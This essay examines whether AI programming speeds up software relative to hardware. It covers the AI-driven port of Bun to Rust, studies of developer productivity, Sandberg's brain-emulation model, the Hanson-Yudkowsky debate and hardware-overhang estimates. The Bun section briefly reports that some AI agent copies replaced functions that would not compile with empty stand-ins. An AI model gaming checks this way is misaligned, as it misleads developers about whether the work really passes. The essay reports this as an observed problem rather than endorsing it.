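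Even when labour is cheap, changing one part of a program can still break another. Someone also has to check that the new version does what the old one did, under the conditions it will face. Regehr mentions flight 501 of the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed in 1996 after engineers reused software from the Ariane 4, which had a different flight path. The people who rely on a program also have to accept the new version, however quickly programmers wrote it. If programs became cheaper, people would want many more of them, as Hanson expects, and those would need maintenance too.

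### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript code outside a web browser, went through one of these fast rewrites in May 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes using AI to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and suffered from crashes and memory leaks, many caused by mistakes that Rust's compiler catches before a program runs. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, during which they could have done nothing else for Bun, and he thinks they would never have done it by hand.

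Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. After that, up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 worked at the same time. One copy translated each piece of code, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. At first the copies undid one another's work, and later some replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, until Sumner changed their instructions.

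On 4 May alone, the copies added nearly 800,000 lines of code, none of which worked yet and some of which they later replaced. They spent most of the remaining time fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and then test failures, until the new version passed all of Bun's tests on all six combinations of operating system and chip type. At the prices Anthropic charges other developers, the AI work would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of the old program.

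The existing tests made this possible. They contain about a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so Sumner could run the same tests on the old and new versions, and nobody had to decide again what Bun should do.

Even so, the tests missed 19 faults that the team has since found and fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. In one case, an instruction was inside a debugging check. Zig runs such an instruction in every build of the program, but Rust leaves it out of the version for users, so a feature that worked during development failed in that version.

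The new version also fixes 128 old bugs and runs 2% to 5% faster. Programs that run on Bun get this speedup without being changed. In a test that packaged the same project 2,000 times in a row, memory use dropped from 6,745 MB to 609 MB, and much of that drop came from further work on memory leaks. Some of the waste that Wirth complained about can evidently be removed with little effort.

Sumner merged the new code into the main version of Bun on 14 May, but he wasn't yet confident enough to release it. The team completed eleven rounds of security review and set up continuous automatic tests with unusual inputs. On 17 June Anthropic released the first version of its programming tool Claude Code to run on the new Bun. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed on 19 July that Claude Code contained the new Bun, and noted that Bun's developers had so far offered it to the public only as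 a test version. That was 77 days after work began, so the translation took up at most a seventh of the time to a full release.

Most of these details come from Sumner's own account, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He also chose the easiest kind of rewrite, asking for a close translation that kept the architecture and leaving much of the work of making the code typical of Rust until later. The port is therefore more like moving a program to a chip with different instructions than redesigning it for thousands of cores.

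The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison quotes, took the port as a sign that projects are no longer tied to the programming language they started with. That seems right for projects tested as thoroughly as Bun, but much less certain for the many programs with few tests.

### Twice as many changes at one company

In an ordinary company, the gains from AI are smaller. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity with AI within a year, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that colleagues can review before anyone adds it to a program. The monthly number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

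AI tools probably account for only part of the increase. He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using the tools, relative to coworkers in the same month whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods gave average increases of 14% and 18%, neither of which was statistically significant by the usual standard. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

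The gain was much larger in new code than in old. In projects the company had started since 2022, developers who adopted AI produced 44% more pull requests. In older projects the increase was 12%, which could be due to chance. The newer projects also use more modern technology, so age may not be the only cause. Still, a gap this large weakens the case that AI will adapt old programs quickly.

Reviewers became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each handled about twice as many. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while automated reviews covered about 84%, up from about 19%. AI-written changes that people reviewed took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval than other changes of similar size.

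Evidence from other projects is less clear. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers merge agents' pull requests faster than people's, though four of the five agents' requests drew more comments. The faster merging may be partly because the agents had easier tasks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no detectable AI use. The review rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active users of AI account for most of it.

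### From more code to more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code leads to finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for developers who use all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone.

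| Measure of activity | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Much of the gain from faster coding disappears before release because people still have to review and combine the code. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next is 0.25, which corresponds to a ρ of −3 in the formula for researchers and experiment compute. If both inputs have equal weight and human effort stays the same, doubling the supply of code raises the output of the next stage by a factor of 1.21, and an unlimited supply raises it by a factor of only 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26.

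Demirer and colleagues also followed four marketplaces for apps and other programs, including those run by Apple and Google. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps found hardly any users. Either many of these apps are poor, or people need time to discover the good ones, and the data can't show which. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

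*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) found an even weaker link between AI-written code and output. AI wrote an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States, but this raised programmers' quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

All of these studies describe people working with AI, and people slow down the later stages. Digital workers who could also review code and prepare releases would remove most of that delay. The company He and colleagues followed had begun to approve some changes without human review. Digital workers would still have to wait for tests that take a fixed time and for users to decide whether they want the program.

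### Defects and upkeep of AI-written code

If digital programmers wrote poor code quickly, they would add to the maintenance that Lehman found expensive. Short-term evidence doesn't show a sudden drop in quality. At the company that He and colleagues followed, the number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 1.8 by April 2026, while the number that undid earlier changes had grown by a factor of 1.4. After submitting an AI-written change, a developer was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to add a feature.

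However, bug fixes increased by a factor of 2.6. He and colleagues can't tell whether developers were clearing up old bugs or fixing new ones in AI-written code. Their measures also miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that has become harder to change.

Studies disagree about whether AI-generated code is harder to maintain. He and colleagues cite research in which AI-generated code added technical debt, agents' code was later changed more than other code, and maintenance fell on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers found code that others had written with AI no harder to extend than code written without it. The kind of rot Hanson describes can take decades, so nobody could yet have measured it in code from these tools.

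### When hardware could pull ahead

How far hardware could get ahead of software depends partly on the steps in a software redesign that faster programming doesn't shorten. For example, a hypothetical redesign takes 30 months of writing and fixing code and 6 months of user trials. Chip performance per dollar has recently doubled every 21 months, and at that rate it would grow by a factor of 3.3 during the redesign. If digital workers write and fix the code 30 times as fast, the redesign takes 7 months, and chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.26. It would have to double about every four months to grow by a factor of 3.3 during the shorter redesign.

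Factories would make such a fast pace difficult, at least at first. If it did happen, faster programming would no longer help much, because writing the code already takes only one of the seven months. Firms would have to shorten the six-month trials instead. That could be easy in Hanson's economy, where most users would be ems. At a thousand times human speed, six months of use would take them a little over four hours, if the program could run fast enough.

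## How much computing power is waiting when digital workers arrive

To write code thirty times as fast, a firm needs more digital programmers or faster ones, and either way it needs computers to run them on. If computers are already plentiful when engineers build the first digital worker, the firm can run a great many copies at once. Researchers call such a stock of installed computers a "hardware overhang". If the first digital worker instead takes all the computing power that a large project can afford, the project can't run a second one until it can get cheaper chips or more of them.

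### Whether chips or ideas come last

Solomonoff, Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge all predicted, in some form, that computers as powerful as a human brain would be cheap within a few decades. Programmers would then need at most another two decades to write AI software of human ability, so human-level AI would probably arrive before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) start from this prediction in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, where "singularity" means the intelligence explosion that might follow human-level AI.

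Critics usually attack the second step, because people could have fast computers and still not know how to build a mind. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) agrees that they have a point. Better hardware had helped AI in chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software had often helped more. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Sandberg suspected that progress in AI depended on rare insights and on experiments that have to be done one after another, so ten thousand people probably can't do in one year what a thousand can do in ten.

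If ideas do come last, chips will keep improving while researchers look for those ideas. Suppose that in some year the computer for one human-level mind costs $1 billion, and that performance per dollar keeps growing 49% a year, its recent rate. If the software is ready that year, $1 billion buys enough hardware to run one digital worker. If the software arrives a year later, $1 billion buys enough for one and a half from the first day. After a ten-year delay it buys enough for 54, and after twenty years, about 2,900. A developer could instead run fewer copies at higher speed.

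Sandberg concludes that people who are optimistic about software should expect an early transition that at first grows only as fast as Moore's law, while those who are pessimistic should expect a late and very sudden one. He thinks it is hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth transition.

A longer wait for digital workers would leave more spare computing power only if chips kept improving in the meantime. If chips reached their physical limits early, there could be little to spare even if the software came very late.

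Sandberg expects an overhang because extra researchers hardly speed up the search for ideas. By the same reasoning, a million digital researchers would hardly speed it up either. Faster minds would help more than extra ones, but they would still have to wait for experiments.

Sandberg considered a sudden transition dangerous because it would leave little time to make AI systems safe and would reward whoever cut corners. Slowing Moore's law would reduce the overhang, but he doubted that anyone would want to do it. He suggested working harder on brain emulation instead, so that it might arrive while computing power was still scarce. He admitted that neuroscience might be the slow part, in which case emulations would have an overhang too.

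### Which ingredient of emulation comes last

An emulation needs a scan of a brain, enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model, and enough computing power to run the model. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated which of these would come last. He described each uncertain quantity as a range of possibilities, drew a value from every range at random, and worked out when the last ingredient would be ready. He repeated this 100,000 times with the following inputs:

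- The computing power for one brain depends on how much detail matters. The model centres on a detailed simulation of the electrical behaviour of neurons, and allows for finer or coarser ones.
- A project can spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computing, with every tenfold range equally likely.
- Computing power per dollar follows an S-shaped curve, fitted to historical data, that eventually levels off.
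- Serious work on scanning whole brains begins within 30 years and typically takes about ten more.
- The neuroscience starts at the same time, but how long it takes is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Sandberg ran the model with two datasets on the history of computing, one by Koh and Magee and one by the economist William Nordhaus. The dates in the table cover only the runs in which emulation arrives.

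| Result | Koh and Magee's data | Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power comes last | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience comes last | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning comes last | 8% | 17% |
| Median arrival | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 |
| Runs in which computers never become good enough | 20% | 51% |

The two columns differ on the main obstacle mostly because of the runs that fail. The first three rows add up to about 100%, so they apparently describe only the successful runs. Once failures are included, computing power is the obstacle in about 65% of all runs with the first set of data and 67% with the second. With Nordhaus's data, many of the hardest cases never succeed, so the first three rows leave them out.

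To measure the overhang, Sandberg calculated how many emulations $1 million of computing could run when the first one works, because an emulation at about that price could compete with a human worker. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, $1 million runs between a thousandth of an emulation and one, since the first project has spent its whole budget on a single brain. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, the number can be far larger. Half of the runs cluster below 1,000 emulations per million dollars, but a quarter reach several billion, and a tenth reach 10^16. The largest numbers occur when the brain is unexpectedly simple and researchers understand it late. Sandberg doesn't know how seriously to take them.

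In Sandberg's model, emulations tend to arrive earlier when scanning or neuroscience is the last ingredient to be ready than when computing power is. Many early arrivals therefore come with an overhang of computing power, so the model doesn't support the rule that early transitions are gentle. This is partly because Sandberg assumed that serious research would start within 30 years, while the wait for computing power could be much longer. For emulation, the order in which the ingredients arrive is a better guide to how gentle the transition would be than the date.

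The order also affects how much warning people would get. If only computing power is missing, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and anyone can estimate when a human brain will become affordable. If neuroscience is missing, the breakthrough may come after decades of no apparent progress. If scanning is the last obstacle, a few scanned brains may be the templates for nearly all emulations.

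Brain scanning has advanced since 2014 but is still far from mapping a human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published one for a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, along with recordings of activity in about 75,000 of its neurons. The recordings matter because a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how strongly each neuron responds to the others. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and more than a million times the volume of the mouse sample.

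All the percentages are based on Sandberg's guesses, and he recommends treating the predictions very cautiously. The model also ignores the cost of electricity. In most runs an emulation uses much more energy than a living brain, and in some it would need more electricity than the world produces. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, energy would make the first emulations even more expensive, so growth might depend on power stations as well as chips.

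### How far the first emulation project could pull ahead

A first emulation that costs $1 billion would be a major scientific achievement but too expensive to be much use as a worker. If hardware keeps improving by 49% a year and nothing else changes, the price would take about 17 years to fall to $1 million. Better emulation code could shorten that wait considerably, and the project with the first working emulation would have a head start in writing that code.

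Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether that head start would matter, among other subjects, online in late 2008. Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller also took part. The debate was later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement.

Hanson expected dozens of groups to try emulating a brain once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than $1 billion. Most would fail within a decade, and the others would learn from their mistakes. When one group succeeded, investors would put a lot of money into its rivals. He couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought the rivals could copy the approach and stay within about a year of the leader.

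The leader would then mainly try to make its emulation cheaper by testing shortcuts and checking that the emulated person stayed sane. Hanson expected "several orders of magnitude" of savings to come easily, but further savings to become hard to find soon after. Three orders of magnitude would cut the price from $1 billion to $1 million without better chips. That reduction would equal 17 years of hardware progress, and computers that could barely run one emulation before could run a thousand.

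Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could save so much computing power without understanding how the emulation worked. He argued that claiming engineers could make a bird emulation a thousand times more efficient is much stronger than claiming they could emulate the bird at all. He thought engineers who could make emulated people that much more efficient without driving them insane could also make them more intelligent. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably simulate far more detail than it needed, so engineers could make the early savings by removing the excess.

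Hanson's answer is reasonable for the early savings. Engineers can remove a chemical process from the simulation and test whether the person behaves as before, even if they can't explain how the person thinks. But if the first emulation already used the coarsest model that works, there would be little excess to remove. When chips are scarce, a project would have a strong reason to start with such a model, so the easy savings may be smallest then.

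Shulman expected the leader to pull much further ahead. Until the first emulation becomes cheap, a project can improve its code only as fast as its human engineers work. Once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human one costs to hire, the project can copy its best people, and computing power becomes the limit. Shulman described this with three quantities: the knowledge s that researchers have accumulated, in researcher-years, the amount of hardware h, and the number of emulated researchers e that each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows as

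ds/dt = h × e(s)

This is the software loop again, with e rising as knowledge grows. Shulman argued that the result depends heavily on h, the amount of hardware. With little hardware, each improvement adds only a few researchers, and diminishing returns may cancel the gain. With ten times as much hardware, he expected an immediate explosion.

The equation supports only part of this claim. Because h multiplies the whole right-hand side, ten times the hardware would produce ten years of improvements in one year, or in about three if λ, which allows for duplicated effort, is 0.5. A large stock of hardware can therefore move the code towards its limits sooner. But it doesn't make the acceleration any stronger, because whether each doubling comes faster than the last depends on how e rises with s, not on h.

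Hanson objected that owning emulations gives a firm no special advantage in improving them. Suppose an hour of an emulated engineer's time costs $10 in computing and rents for $100. If the firm uses that hour for its own research, it gives up $100 in rent, which is what a rival would have to pay for the same hour. Shulman replied that while the leader keeps the technology to itself, rivals can't rent emulations, so only the leader can buy research so cheaply. Miller added that rivals who expected to profit eventually could still borrow whatever they needed.

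Hanson's objection is strongest without a hardware overhang, while Shulman's argument needs one. If the leader can run only a few hundred emulations, it can rent out each one for $100 an hour, so using one for research really does cost that much in lost rent. If it can run ten million, it soon runs out of customers willing to pay $100. The rent for one more emulation then falls towards $10, and research by the leader's own copies becomes very cheap.

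The value of a one-year lead could also depend heavily on how much hardware the leader has. If its computers can barely run one emulation at human speed, the lead adds a year of one engineer's work. If they can run thousands at a thousand times human speed, each copy has a thousand subjective years to work before rivals catch up. Shulman thought that a government could get this much hardware by taking over its country's data centres, and that a private firm could rent it with money from books, games and music that its emulations made and sold online.

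Miller described a much slower start. A group with $300 million might rent computers when demand is low and use roughly $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours, long enough to prove that its emulation worked. The emulation might take ten seconds to simulate one second of human thought. It would be useless as a worker, but people would see it and expect cheap emulations within their lifetimes. Governments might then spend trillions trying to develop them first, years before emulations did much of the world's work.

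Renting computers in this way brings the first success forward to a time when chips are scarcer, which shrinks any overhang. It also gives chip makers years to prepare, and they could expand their factories before the customers exist, as long as investors believed the forecasts.

### How many AI researchers existing chips could run

AI has relied on hardware much more since 2010 than Sandberg's evidence suggested it would. Developers have made much of their progress by training larger models on more chips. By his reasoning, hardware should then be the last requirement met, and the first AI system able to replace a researcher should cost nearly as much as a laboratory can afford, leaving no overhang of computing power.

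Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it, so once training is finished, the same chips can run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second.

A short calculation gives a similar number. Training on a word takes about three times as much computation as generating one, because the program also has to work backwards through the network to adjust it. If a developer trains a model on W words in T seconds, the same chips could generate about 3W/T words a second. At v words a second for each copy,

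number of copies = 3W / (T × v)

Suppose the developer trains on 10 trillion words for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. The same chips could then run about 390,000 copies of the model, each at ten words a second. This number doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model needs proportionally more computing power both to train and to run. The real number may be lower, since chips often work less efficiently when generating text than when training.

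Larger training runs increase the overhang. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with 100 times the computing power trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much text, so the chips used for training can then run ten times as many copies. Eth and Davidson cite growth of 4 to 5 times a year in the computing power used to train leading models. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about three years, so they expect many millions of copies within a few years.

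The future stock of computing power is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projects that chip makers could supply the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100s for training, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The main constraints on production are high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. These chips would support a training run 5,000 to 300,000 times as large as GPT-4's. By the Chinchilla rule, they could run 70 to 550 times as many copies of the new model as GPT-4's chips could run of GPT-4.

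One copy may do less work than one researcher, though. Reasoning models do better when they use more computing power on each problem, so Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that the first fully capable systems will need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. In that case, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

Developers also need chips to serve paying customers, train the next model and run experiments, which took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The table reduces the 390,000 copies to account for these uses. The last column shows how much faster research would go in a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers, again with λ at 0.5. It leaves out any further limits from a shortage of computing power for experiments.

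| Use of the chips | Work of how many experts | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| All chips run copies, each as productive as an expert | 390,000 | 20 times |
| 90% of the chips do other work | 39,000 | 6.3 times |
| As above, and an expert's second takes 100 seconds | 390 | 1.2 times |
| As above, and an expert's second takes 1,000 seconds | 39 | 1.02 times |

The same chips can therefore amount to a huge overhang or almost none, depending mostly on how much computing power a digital researcher needs for each task. A laboratory could have enormous data centres and still be short of hardware in Sandberg's sense if its first AI researcher were as good as a person but too expensive to use widely.

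If digital researchers proved very valuable, a developer would probably move chips to them from other uses. It could raise prices for customers, postpone the next training run or rent more chips. But if several laboratories succeeded at about the same time, they would bid for the same chips. Until factories could make more, chip owners would take much of the profit, and a digital worker might cost nearly as much as the human it replaced.

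### How long a shortage would last

A shortage of computing power for AI would probably not last long. In recent years, the world's stock of AI computing power has multiplied by about 3.3 each year, and the efficiency of running AI by about 3.2. If a laboratory's own stock grew as fast, it could run about ten times as many digital researchers each year. The 390 expert-equivalents in the table would become about 4,000 after one year and 40,000 after two, even if the researchers didn't speed up this growth. Their number would grow more slowly if laboratories gave each task more computing power, as they have done with reasoning models.

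An emulation project could wait much longer. If its code stopped improving and its budget stayed the same, it could run more emulations only as chip performance per dollar improved, and a hundredfold increase would take more than eleven years. Hanson's easy savings could remove most of that wait, and heavy investment could shorten it further. Without either, the emulation economy would grow slowly at first because it would lack computers.

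While computing power is scarce, there are too few digital researchers to speed up either software or hardware much, so their work can't put one far ahead of the other. Each new batch of chips allows more researchers to run and gives them more computing power for experiments. Software improvements that let each researcher run on less computing power also ease the shortage.

With a large overhang, software can speed up at once, while new chip designs still have to wait for factories. To illustrate how far software could get in the meantime, Forethought starts with 30,000 AI systems that match top experts and think 30 times as fast as people. Software progress equal to six years at the recent overall pace (a millionfold increase in effective compute) might turn them into 30 million systems that think 120 times as fast as people.

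That is a thousand times as many systems, each thinking four times as fast, so total thinking rises 4,000-fold. The remaining factor of 250 goes into making each system more capable. The split comes from a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The illustration assumes that software can improve that much on chips designed for earlier models. If software gains stopped at a factor of a thousand, the laboratory would have used up most of its overhang, and the size of its digital workforce would again depend on how quickly factories delivered chips.
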